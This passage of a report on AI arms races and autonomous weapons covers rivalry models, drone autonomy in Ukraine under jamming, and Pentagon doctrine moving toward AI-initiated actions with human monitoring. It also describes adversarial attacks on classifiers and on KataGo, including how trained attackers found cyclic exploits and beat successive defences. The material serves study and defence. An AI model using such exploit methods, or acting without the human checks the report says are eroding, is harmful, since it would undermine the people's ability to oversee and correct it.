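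No team in the model is reckless or mistaken. With two teams and *e* at 1, each can expect a result worth 0.25, since it wins half the time and half of its wins succeed. If both chose complete safety, each could expect 0.5, but either could then gain by secretly cutting its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and agreements that hold teams to a safer level than they would choose alone. States have the same reason to hold treaty talks.

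### What rivals know and how far apart they are

The result changes when teams have more information. If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', a strong team can be careful, while a weak one has to take more risk. Each team's safety level is then *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends only on the gap between the top two teams. The runner-up is willing to cut its precautions until it values winning at that level of risk no more than letting the leader win. The leader has to cut just enough to stay ahead, so its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to 1.

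For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, ignorance is always safest. Halving enmity makes two teams completely safe only if neither knows how capable it is, and a modern army usually has some idea. If each team knows only its own capability, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 56%, or to 42% if both teams' capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as information increasing the danger, but they acknowledge that openness can be safer than secrecy when enmity is lower.

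Secrecy may look even worse in a competition that lasts for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can be sure the other is holding back.

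In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead assume that a lead only makes winning more likely. How much a small lead helps depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions is more tempting when it is likely to decide the outcome. When rivals can see each other's positions, they compete less if they are far apart but cut their precautions sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition is the stronger effect except in highly decisive races, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge.

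Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it too set off a race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. These cases show how the model works but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked an example for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals.

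The missile race is the closest parallel to the Beijing parade. In both cases a display persuaded American officials that they were behind without showing how good the rival's weapons were. On this model, proof that one country's drones were much better than the other's would ease the competition, but it could become more dangerous if the drones proved nearly equal.

However, a large lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a modest version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The trailing state waits if it has little chance of winning or does not much mind losing, and the race is then safer than if the two were level. If it is capable enough to win and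 badly wants to avoid losing, it gambles on technology it barely understands, because it can win only by taking that risk. The race then becomes safer as the trailing state catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

They also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is low and the leader and the laggard must each decide whether to use their most powerful version. If using it carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both use it immediately. Between 17% and 20% only the leader does, and above 20% both wait. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use their most powerful versions and raise the overall danger. Stafford and colleagues see a similar possibility with autonomous weapons, where partial progress on safety might persuade governments that the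 weapons are safe enough to field while serious risks remain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that democracies value avoiding a disaster more than autocracies do, since democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy racing an autocracy responds to its rival's corner-cutting by choosing less safety than it would against another democracy. If democracies are more careful with weapons, competition could reduce that difference.

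### Whether the models fit weapons

Precautions often improve a weapon's performance, although these models assume that they always reduce it. A drone that crashes, loses its target or attacks its own side is a bad weapon, so its owner has a strong reason to fix it. Scharre notes that militaries often insist on equipment that can survive harsher conditions than commercial products can, even if it is heavier or harder to use. Unreliable drones slowed the Pentagon's Replicator programme and gave it no advantage.

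The stakes are usually lower too. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a next-generation fighter or tank, even between bitter enemies, because the loser would have only a slightly worse weapon. The same is probably true of an uncrewed jet that flies beside a crewed one. In the model, enmity (*e*) is high only when losing would be a grave blow, and leaders may exaggerate the harm. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that believes him will act as if *e* were close to 1, even if the next drone would make little difference.

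An unsafe weapon also tends to harm its owner first, which weakens the incentive to cut corners but does not remove it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner takes the risk even though it suffers the full harm of its own disaster. If the accident hurts only the winner, a team has less to fear from losing, because its rival's project may fail without harming anyone else. Suppose a rival's accident leaves a team with a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both at 1, the same derivation then gives a safety level of about 0.67 instead of 0.5, which is still far from complete safety. In a separate model by Stafford and colleagues, the main results also hold when most of the harm falls on the state that deployed the technology.

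Armed forces tolerate a great deal of harm to their own people. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents in the United States during the Second World War, when the US military was rapidly changing its aircraft. Scharre reports that over 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, almost a third of all deaths in the forces.

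His clearest example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case shows that a military will skip tests even on an aircraft that carries its own troops. But no foreign rival was about to field a better Osprey, so it also shows that ordinary budget pressure can lead to skipped tests without a race.

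*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) isolates rivalry better, though its participants were ordinary people rather than officials. The 338 people in the main analysis played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. As with many weapon accidents, the harm fell on the player who took the risk. Unsafe choices raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

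Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would choose safety more often. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although the statistical evidence was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included. The findings suggest that people respond more to their opponent's choices than to the level of risk, but a new experiment is needed to test this.

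Military competition also has no fixed end. An army that fields a poor drone this year can replace it next year, so falling behind is rarely permanent. But armies never reach a natural point to stop and finish testing.

Rivalry is therefore most likely to make states careless about failures that they would not notice in peacetime or would not suffer from themselves. A drone that crashes during an exercise embarrasses its makers, who then fix the fault. Software that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, or that an enemy can fool with a new kind of decoy, may pass every exercise. The victims may be civilians or an ally's pilots, and if the mistake starts a wider war, the harm is shared in much the way that Armstrong and colleagues assume.

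### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Horowitz rejects the idea of an AI arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology. "We don't talk about an electricity arms race," he told the *New York Times*. Scharre makes the same comparison and argues that the greatest advantages may come from civilian uses that make a country richer. CEPA adds that most of the leading AI companies are driven by profit and do not build weapons, and that nobody agrees on how to measure who is ahead.

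The comparison works for AI as a whole but less well for particular weapons. Steel and steam engines had many civilian uses before 1914, but Britain and Germany still had an arms race in the warships that used them. Drones built to fly beside fighter jets are likewise weapons that each side can compare with the other's.

Scharre's main objection concerns spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview that Rodriguez summarises, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" won by the organisation that learns to use the technology best.

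The $5 billion figure covers AI research, while the recent $13 billion request covers autonomous systems, so the implied growth of 15 to 17% a year before inflation is unreliable evidence of an arms race. Wallace's threshold also applies to total military spending, and a tenfold increase in a budget of this size would not necessarily push the total above it.

That last point also counts against Scharre, because a test based on total spending will miss a race to be first with a new technology, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race to pile up existing weapons. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP when the military as a whole took more than a third, so it was also roughly 1% of military spending. Yet few people would deny that its scientists thought they were racing Germany for the bomb.

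Scharre worries that the belief in a race could itself lead states to cut corners on testing, whether or not their spending meets any definition of an arms race. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* goes further and predicts that states competing for first place will neglect safety. The models support a more conditional forecast, in which the neglect depends on how much the rivals fear losing and how close they believe the race is. Such beliefs can be wrong for years. Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb, and Albert Einstein later said that if he had known this, he would have done nothing to help the United States build one.

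## Why speed, jamming and numbers push people out of decisions

Soldiers in Ukraine learn within weeks what enemy drones and jammers can do, while governments can be wrong about a distant rival's weapons for years. Both armies in Ukraine now use software for jobs that pilots used to do. Some attacks arrive too fast for a person to handle, jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and a force that needs one pilot per drone cannot use all the drones its factories build. Each of these pressures can turn a team of people and machines into a largely automatic system, even if commanders want to keep people in charge.

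### Speed

A drone flying at 50 metres a second reaches a defender 40 seconds after being spotted 2 kilometres away. In that time, one operator can look at the screen, check whether a friendly aircraft is due and decide whether to fire. If twenty drones arrive together, the operator has 2 seconds for each.

In general, an operator can spend *Rk*/(*vn*) seconds on each drone, where *R* is the detection distance, *v* the drones' speed, *n* their number and *k* the number of operators sharing the work. The real figure is lower because the defender's shot takes time to reach its target. If an interceptor needs 15 seconds, the operator has 25 seconds to decide on all twenty drones, or 1.25 seconds each.

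Defenders can gain time by detecting drones farther away or adding operators. If radar detects the drones at 10 kilometres, one operator has 10 seconds for each, before allowing for the interceptor's flight. Five operators have the same time per drone if detection comes at 2 kilometres. But an attacker can cancel the gain by sending more drones or faster ones, and Russia is doing both. On 28 August 2026 it attacked Ukraine with 96 strike drones, about 70% of them jet-powered, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. A month later, Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, citing internal Russian documents, said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. If a jet drone flies at 150 metres a second, it covers the last 2 kilometres in about 13 seconds, so one operator facing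 twenty of them has about two-thirds of a second for each.

Nobody can check a target in that time. The crew can either approve the whole group at once or, as the crews of ships' guns do, let the system fire unless they stop it. Either way, software selects the individual objects to shoot at.

Attackers face a similar problem with moving targets. Drone pilots contend with signal delays of two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers 44 to 67 metres in that time. Software on the drone can react to the camera image without that delay.

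### Jamming

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by broadcasting powerful noise on the drone's frequencies. Russian units carry portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so the link often fails in the last seconds of an attack. Hills and buildings block signals too. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones.

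A drone that loses the link to its pilot must abandon the attack or continue alone. Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation, lets it continue. With VGI-9, a widely used system, if jamming begins on the way to the target area, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jammer. The pilot then finds a target on the video and locks the software on to it, and the software steers the final dive. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly.

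The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a strike of this kind near the village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones that were attacking a warehouse. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, tried again with a Bumblebee, the drone that can complete an attack after a person selects the target. They compared the camera image with a digital map, agreed on the building and flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal during the dive but still hit an outside wall. Jamming removed the men's control over the last part of the flight, but only after they had chosen the target.

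The time between that choice and the impact is growing. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes Underdog, a small module that adds terminal guidance to other firms' drones. Early versions could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had grown to 2,000 metres. For a drone flying at 25 metres a second, that lengthens the unsupervised dive from 16 seconds to 80. The longer range lets the pilot lock on well outside the jammer's reach. It also leaves more time for conditions at the target to change, such as a bus stopping beside it, when nobody can call off the attack.

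The software can also infer which object the pilot meant to select. A pilot called Mex told Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that his system had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he marks a point from 2 or 3 kilometres away, it adjusts its aim to the car. That helps when the picture is poor, but if two vehicles are close together, the software could aim at the wrong one.

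Armies can also respond to jamming without giving software more discretion. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot block, so the pilot can steer until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

### Reported hit rates

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters a higher figure for remotely piloted drones in 2024, saying their hit rate had fallen to 30–50%. The trade publication DroneXL (2026), citing the *Times* investigation, puts the Bumblebee's autonomous hit rate at over 70%.

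| Type of drone | Reported hit rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small, cheap, remotely piloted | 10–15% | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
| Remotely piloted by highly skilled operators | 30–50% | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
| Remotely piloted, 2024 | 30–50% | Unnamed Ukrainian official, to Reuters |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers |
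| Bumblebee | Over 70% | DroneXL, citing the *New York Times* |

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. Manufacturers want to sell the systems, and units may save their guided drones for targets that suit them. CSIS says that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the ranges it gives imply 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Landing within a "reasonable radius" counts as a hit, so a hit may damage a tank without disabling it.

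Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that they tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This can be consistent with the hit rates, because jamming lowers a pilot's overall rate. Suppose a skilled pilot hits 80% of the time with a clear signal, but jamming defeats half of the flights. The pilot's overall rate is then 40%. Software that hits 70% of the time with or without a signal is less accurate than the pilot with a clear signal, but it destroys more targets overall. The case for terminal guidance therefore depends on how much jamming the drones meet. It is strong in Ukraine, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

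### One pilot for each drone

An army with 1,000 pilots can fly at most 1,000 remotely piloted drones at once. Lipa's strike needed two people for one drone. Russia and Ukraine each build several million drones a year, so an army can run short of trained people before it runs short of drones.

Terminal guidance eases the shortage while still letting people choose the targets. If the hit rate rises from 15% to 75%, the same pilots get five times as many hits from the same number of flights. They also need less training, since soldiers can learn the automatic features in half an hour to a day. One Ukrainian company's navigation module costs $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

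These drones are still a minority. In 2024 Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). By the end of that year NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. But according to the *Times*, drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

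The labour saving would be larger if one person could supervise many drones. Designers have linked drones through a shared app, so pilots can pass control to one another or time several attacks closely together. An operator who takes 15 seconds to check a target can approve 240 an hour if they appear at even intervals. But if twenty drones find targets in the same minute, the operator can check only four in that time. The other sixteen must wait, draining their batteries, or attack without approval. Jamming makes the shortage of operators worse, because every drone needs a working video link to show the operator what it has found.

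Armies can train more people instead. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030 for civilian and military work (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). Removing soldiers from the battlefield also doesn't always reduce the number of operators. In the first three months of 2026, Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions, and drones and robots captured a Russian position without infantry. In a comparable operation in December 2024, people steered the robots remotely. Ukraine is heavily outnumbered, so it has a stronger reason than Russia to replace remote control with autonomy.

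### Drones that find their own targets

In 2025 CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield, and that December the *Times* knew of no drone that automated every step of a mission. But in April 2026 Bondar wrote that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

Ukrainian analysts who took apart captured Russian V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but no equipment for an operator to control the drones. In combat, V2Us have flown through jamming, apparently selected targets and used painted markings to recognise one another and fly in groups. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who examined some of them, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*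 (2025).

The missing radio is good evidence that nobody approves the target during the flight. It does not prove that the drone chooses one, because a drone without a radio could fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. The claim of independent target selection therefore depends on how the drones behaved, which observers may have misread. Most of the evidence also comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Even so, it is stronger than the anonymous statements about Russia's Lancet, because investigators examined the hardware.

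Ukraine's Hornet may also be an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense, like the radar-hunting munition. Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them at military targets as they found them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). His account leaves open whether an operator confirms each target. If nobody does, the Hornet meets the Pentagon's definition, but speed would not be the reason for leaving people out. A 100-mile flight at 50 metres a second takes almost 54 minutes, so a person would have time to decide if the link held and there were enough operators.

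In an older claim, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that around mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without human approval. His account is the only source for the story, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people. Officials have been discussing with companies whether to loosen the ban, according to Tom's Hardware.

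A drone that attacks whatever resembles a truck can be quite simple, but according to the *Times*, no one has yet built one that can stay in the air for hours, tell many kinds of target apart and rank them without help. A Ukrainian captain who introduces new technology to his brigade compared the remaining work to climbing the Empire State Building, with his side on the first floor. When NORDA showed a *Times* reporter its software chasing a car, the car was alone, in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way. CSIS found that true swarms, in which drones make decisions together, had not got past small experiments.

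An expert told the Ukrainian news agency UNN that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone into a threat to civilians or its own side (*Without GPS and constant communication*). He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the right area before the software starts searching.

### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

The United States is planning for the same pressures. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change or publish the text. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported in June that a new chapter on the future predicts a shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to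 adopt completely autonomous systems".

Asked about this, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be consistent with the chapter, which describes the future rather than current practice. The official did not say which decisions count as critical. But a person who monitors actions that AI initiates is on the loop, not in it, so the promise would no longer hold for targeting decisions once such systems made them. Some analysts dispute even the official's account of current practice. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) mentions analysts who say that US forces used autonomous weapons against Iran, though it does not identify the weapons.

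The doctrine also tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and says that automation cannot replace human thinking. It warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but provides none. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use.

Human monitoring is also least dependable in the situations where the authors want these systems used. When twenty drones arrive together, the supervisor has no time to intervene, and jamming cuts the link to the weapon. A person may still be at the screen, but they are prone to automation bias and have little chance of stopping a mistake. An army that adopts monitoring because approval is too slow may find monitoring too slow as well.

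### When delay is useful

The case for speed is strongest in defence against incoming weapons. Waiting is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that waiting will reveal a mistake in time to stop it, *L* is the harm that stopping it would prevent, and *c* is the expected harm from waiting. When a missile is ten seconds from a ship, *c* is close to the loss of the ship and its crew. A mistake is also less likely, since few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed.

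Even in defence, *p* is not zero. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado in 2003, but if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew. Automatic fire is easier to justify when no crewed friendly aircraft are flying nearby, because mistakenly shooting down a friendly drone would destroy only the drone.

Delay usually does less harm in a planned attack on a building than in missile defense. If a ten-minute check has a 2% chance of revealing that the building is a school, commanders should make the check unless the delay would do more than one-fiftieth as much harm as hitting a school. It rarely would, because the target is fixed. A truck about to disappear into a forest leaves less time to check, but letting it go usually does far less harm than letting a missile through.

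An attacking army often sets its own pace. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the war against Iran in 2026, or one every 86 seconds. At that rate, twenty officers working 12 hours each could still give every target about 14 minutes. How carefully people check targets therefore depends on staffing and commanders' demands, rather than on the speed of an incoming weapon. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgment instead of simply approving the machine's recommendations. The title of Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, indicates a related worry that critics raised at a Washington hearing in September.

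Faster software can also give people more time to check targets. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg News that a program could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. According to the doctrine, AI will also compare data from several sensors. Such tools would make attacks safer if commanders used the time saved to review doubtful cases, but not if they used it to add targets.

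Delay is most valuable when an attack might start or widen a war. The Lowy Institute recounts how Horowitz imagines the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with American ships programmed to fire automatically at any Soviet ship that broke the blockade. In theory, this would have strengthened deterrence, because Moscow would have known that nobody could call off the shot if it sent a ship through. But the Americans would have had to prove that the ships were automatic, and Moscow might have thought the warning was a bluff. A fault could also have caused a ship to fire first. If both sides had used such ships, each side's software could have reacted to the other's before either government understood what was happening.

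Automatic fire would also have removed President John F. Kennedy's choice to let a ship through the blockade. On 25 October 1962 he let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* pass after its crew identified it by radio, which gave Moscow more time to back down. A ship programmed to fire on every Soviet vessel that crossed the line would have fired on the tanker unless its programmers had foreseen that exception.

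## Why autonomous weapons behave unexpectedly

The imagined blockade ship would have fired on the *Bucharest* even with its hardware and code working. Learned software can go wrong in less obvious ways, sometimes because of an enemy or a routine update. An imaginary drone that hunts mobile rocket launchers makes the causes easier to compare.

### Written rules and unforeseen cases

Suppose engineers give the drone a thermal camera and a hand-written rule to attack any vehicle that is more than eight metres long, has a hot engine and carries a long structure raised at an angle. A launcher about to fire meets all three conditions, but so does a fire engine with its ladder up. The drone would attack the fire engine, and investigators would find no fault in the camera or the code.

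The engineers can at least read the rule, explain the mistake and add a condition. They can also check every combination of conditions in advance, since three yes-or-no conditions have only eight combinations and ten have 1,024. But they cannot so easily list every real object that might fit each combination. The Patriot's classification rules had this weakness in 2003, when a Tornado descending towards its base met the description of an anti-radiation missile.

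An extra condition can also create a new error. If the drone spares any vehicle with flashing lights, it will spare fire engines, but also a launcher whose crew has bolted a flashing light to the roof.

### Learned classifiers and distribution shift

Vehicles look so different from different angles that engineers may train a classifier, software that learns from examples to sort images, instead of writing rules. They give it thousands of labelled pictures of launchers and other vehicles. The training program repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, often millions of them, to bring its answers closer to the labels. The finished classifier turns each new image into a score, and the drone attacks if the score passes a threshold.

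A classifier trained on pictures to tell launchers from lorries stores what it has learned as numbers, with no written description of a launcher. Engineers can look at these numbers but usually cannot work out from them what the classifier has learned. If most of the launcher pictures came from dusty training grounds and most of the lorry pictures from paved roads, the classifier may have learned to recognise dust. Engineers also cannot check every input, because even an image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10<sup>24,082</sup> possible versions.

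Distribution shift occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained and tested in. Suppose an image classifier is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in snow. If a tenth of the test images show snow, it scores 95%. In a winter campaign where four-fifths of the images show snow, it is right only 76% of the time.

A change in how common the targets are can reduce the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct more than the weather can. Imagine that the classifier recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. On a test range with 100 of each, it flags 95 launchers and one other vehicle, so 99% of its alarms are correct. On a road with one launcher for every 1,000 other vehicles, it raises about ten false alarms for each launcher it finds, and only 9% of its alarms are correct. The classifier recognises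 each kind of vehicle as well as it did on the range, but a commander who had seen only the test results would expect far fewer false alarms.

### Opponents who search for mistakes

The drone can also fail because launcher crews deliberately try to fool it. An adversarial attack is an input that an opponent designs to make a learned system fail. Random tests are a poor guide to this danger because they measure how often failures happen by chance. If one image in a million fools the classifier, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing the problem. An opponent with a copy of the software may find such an image in far fewer attempts, because they can use each result to choose the next input.

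Experiments with aerial images show that patterns can interfere with automatic detection. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari et al., 2020) found that a computer-designed pattern over part of a large military asset could hide it from a detector, and described such patterns as a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du et al., 2022), real patterns placed on or near cars significantly reduced a detector's ability to find the cars from above. Lighting, weather and distance make this harder outdoors than on a computer. Neither study tested a weapon in service, so the results do not show how often such patterns would work in war.

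### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go offers more thorough evidence of how hard such weaknesses are to find and remove. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, counted in "visits". At 4,096 visits a move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

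In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program practised against a copy of KataGo that did not change, and it learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attack got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without any exploration, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

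The researchers then trained an attacker against the patched version, and it learned to exploit a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. When KataGo searched 4,096 visits a move, this "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games against the patched program and 97.3% against the original. Even at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attack won 72% of 50 games against the original. The attacker is still a weak Go player that loses to amateurs.

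In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A launcher drone that attacks only when its classifier is very confident could likewise attack in error.

The attack also worked against programs other than the one it was built to beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. The attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had not trained against. An enemy might find a weakness in a commercial detector and try to exploit it in a weapon they have never examined, although the Go results suggest that a copied attack may work much less often unless a person adapts it.

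### Attempts to defend the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker later won none of its 50 games against an updated version of KataGo using 32 visits a move. But after more training against the updated version, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against that version using 4,096 visits a move, with a slightly altered form of the same attack.

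In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs. The first was longer practice against known attacks, which later versions of KataGo had received. For the second, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. In each case they trained a new attacker that beat the defended program.

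| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
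| KataGo after nine rounds of training, first new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training, first new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training, second new attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account of the work. The researchers trained different attackers against different versions, so the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean KataGo became weaker. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, one attacker usually beat the nine-round defender at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096. But another attacker, trained with about a quarter of the computing power used to train that defender, beat it even at 65,536 visits.

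Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to recognise and counter. KataGo had evidently not learned the general pattern from practising on thousands of examples. The researchers also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo explored more.

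Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think that training it against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it completely. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find those attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

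Go should favour the defender, since it suits machines for the same reasons as chess and gives the opponent a limited number of legal moves. A launcher drone, by contrast, must rely on a noisy camera, and the enemy can alter almost anything in its view.

But the Go attackers could also practice without limit against a copy of their opponent, which an army may not be able to do. An army without such a copy learns mainly from real attacks, in which it loses vehicles and crews. It can partly make up for this by capturing weapons, as Ukraine did with the V2U. The Go results are therefore better evidence of what a capable enemy could do after studying a weapon than of how often weapons will fail when first used in battle.

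### Updates that change tested behaviour

After the launcher drone fails in snow, its engineers will probably retrain the classifier with winter pictures. Retraining can change any of the classifier's internal numbers, including those that helped it in summer. The overall error rate may stay the same even if the classifier now makes different errors. Suppose the old and new versions each misclassify 500 of 10,000 test images, but only 250 of those images are misclassified by both. The new version then gets 250 images wrong that the old one got right.

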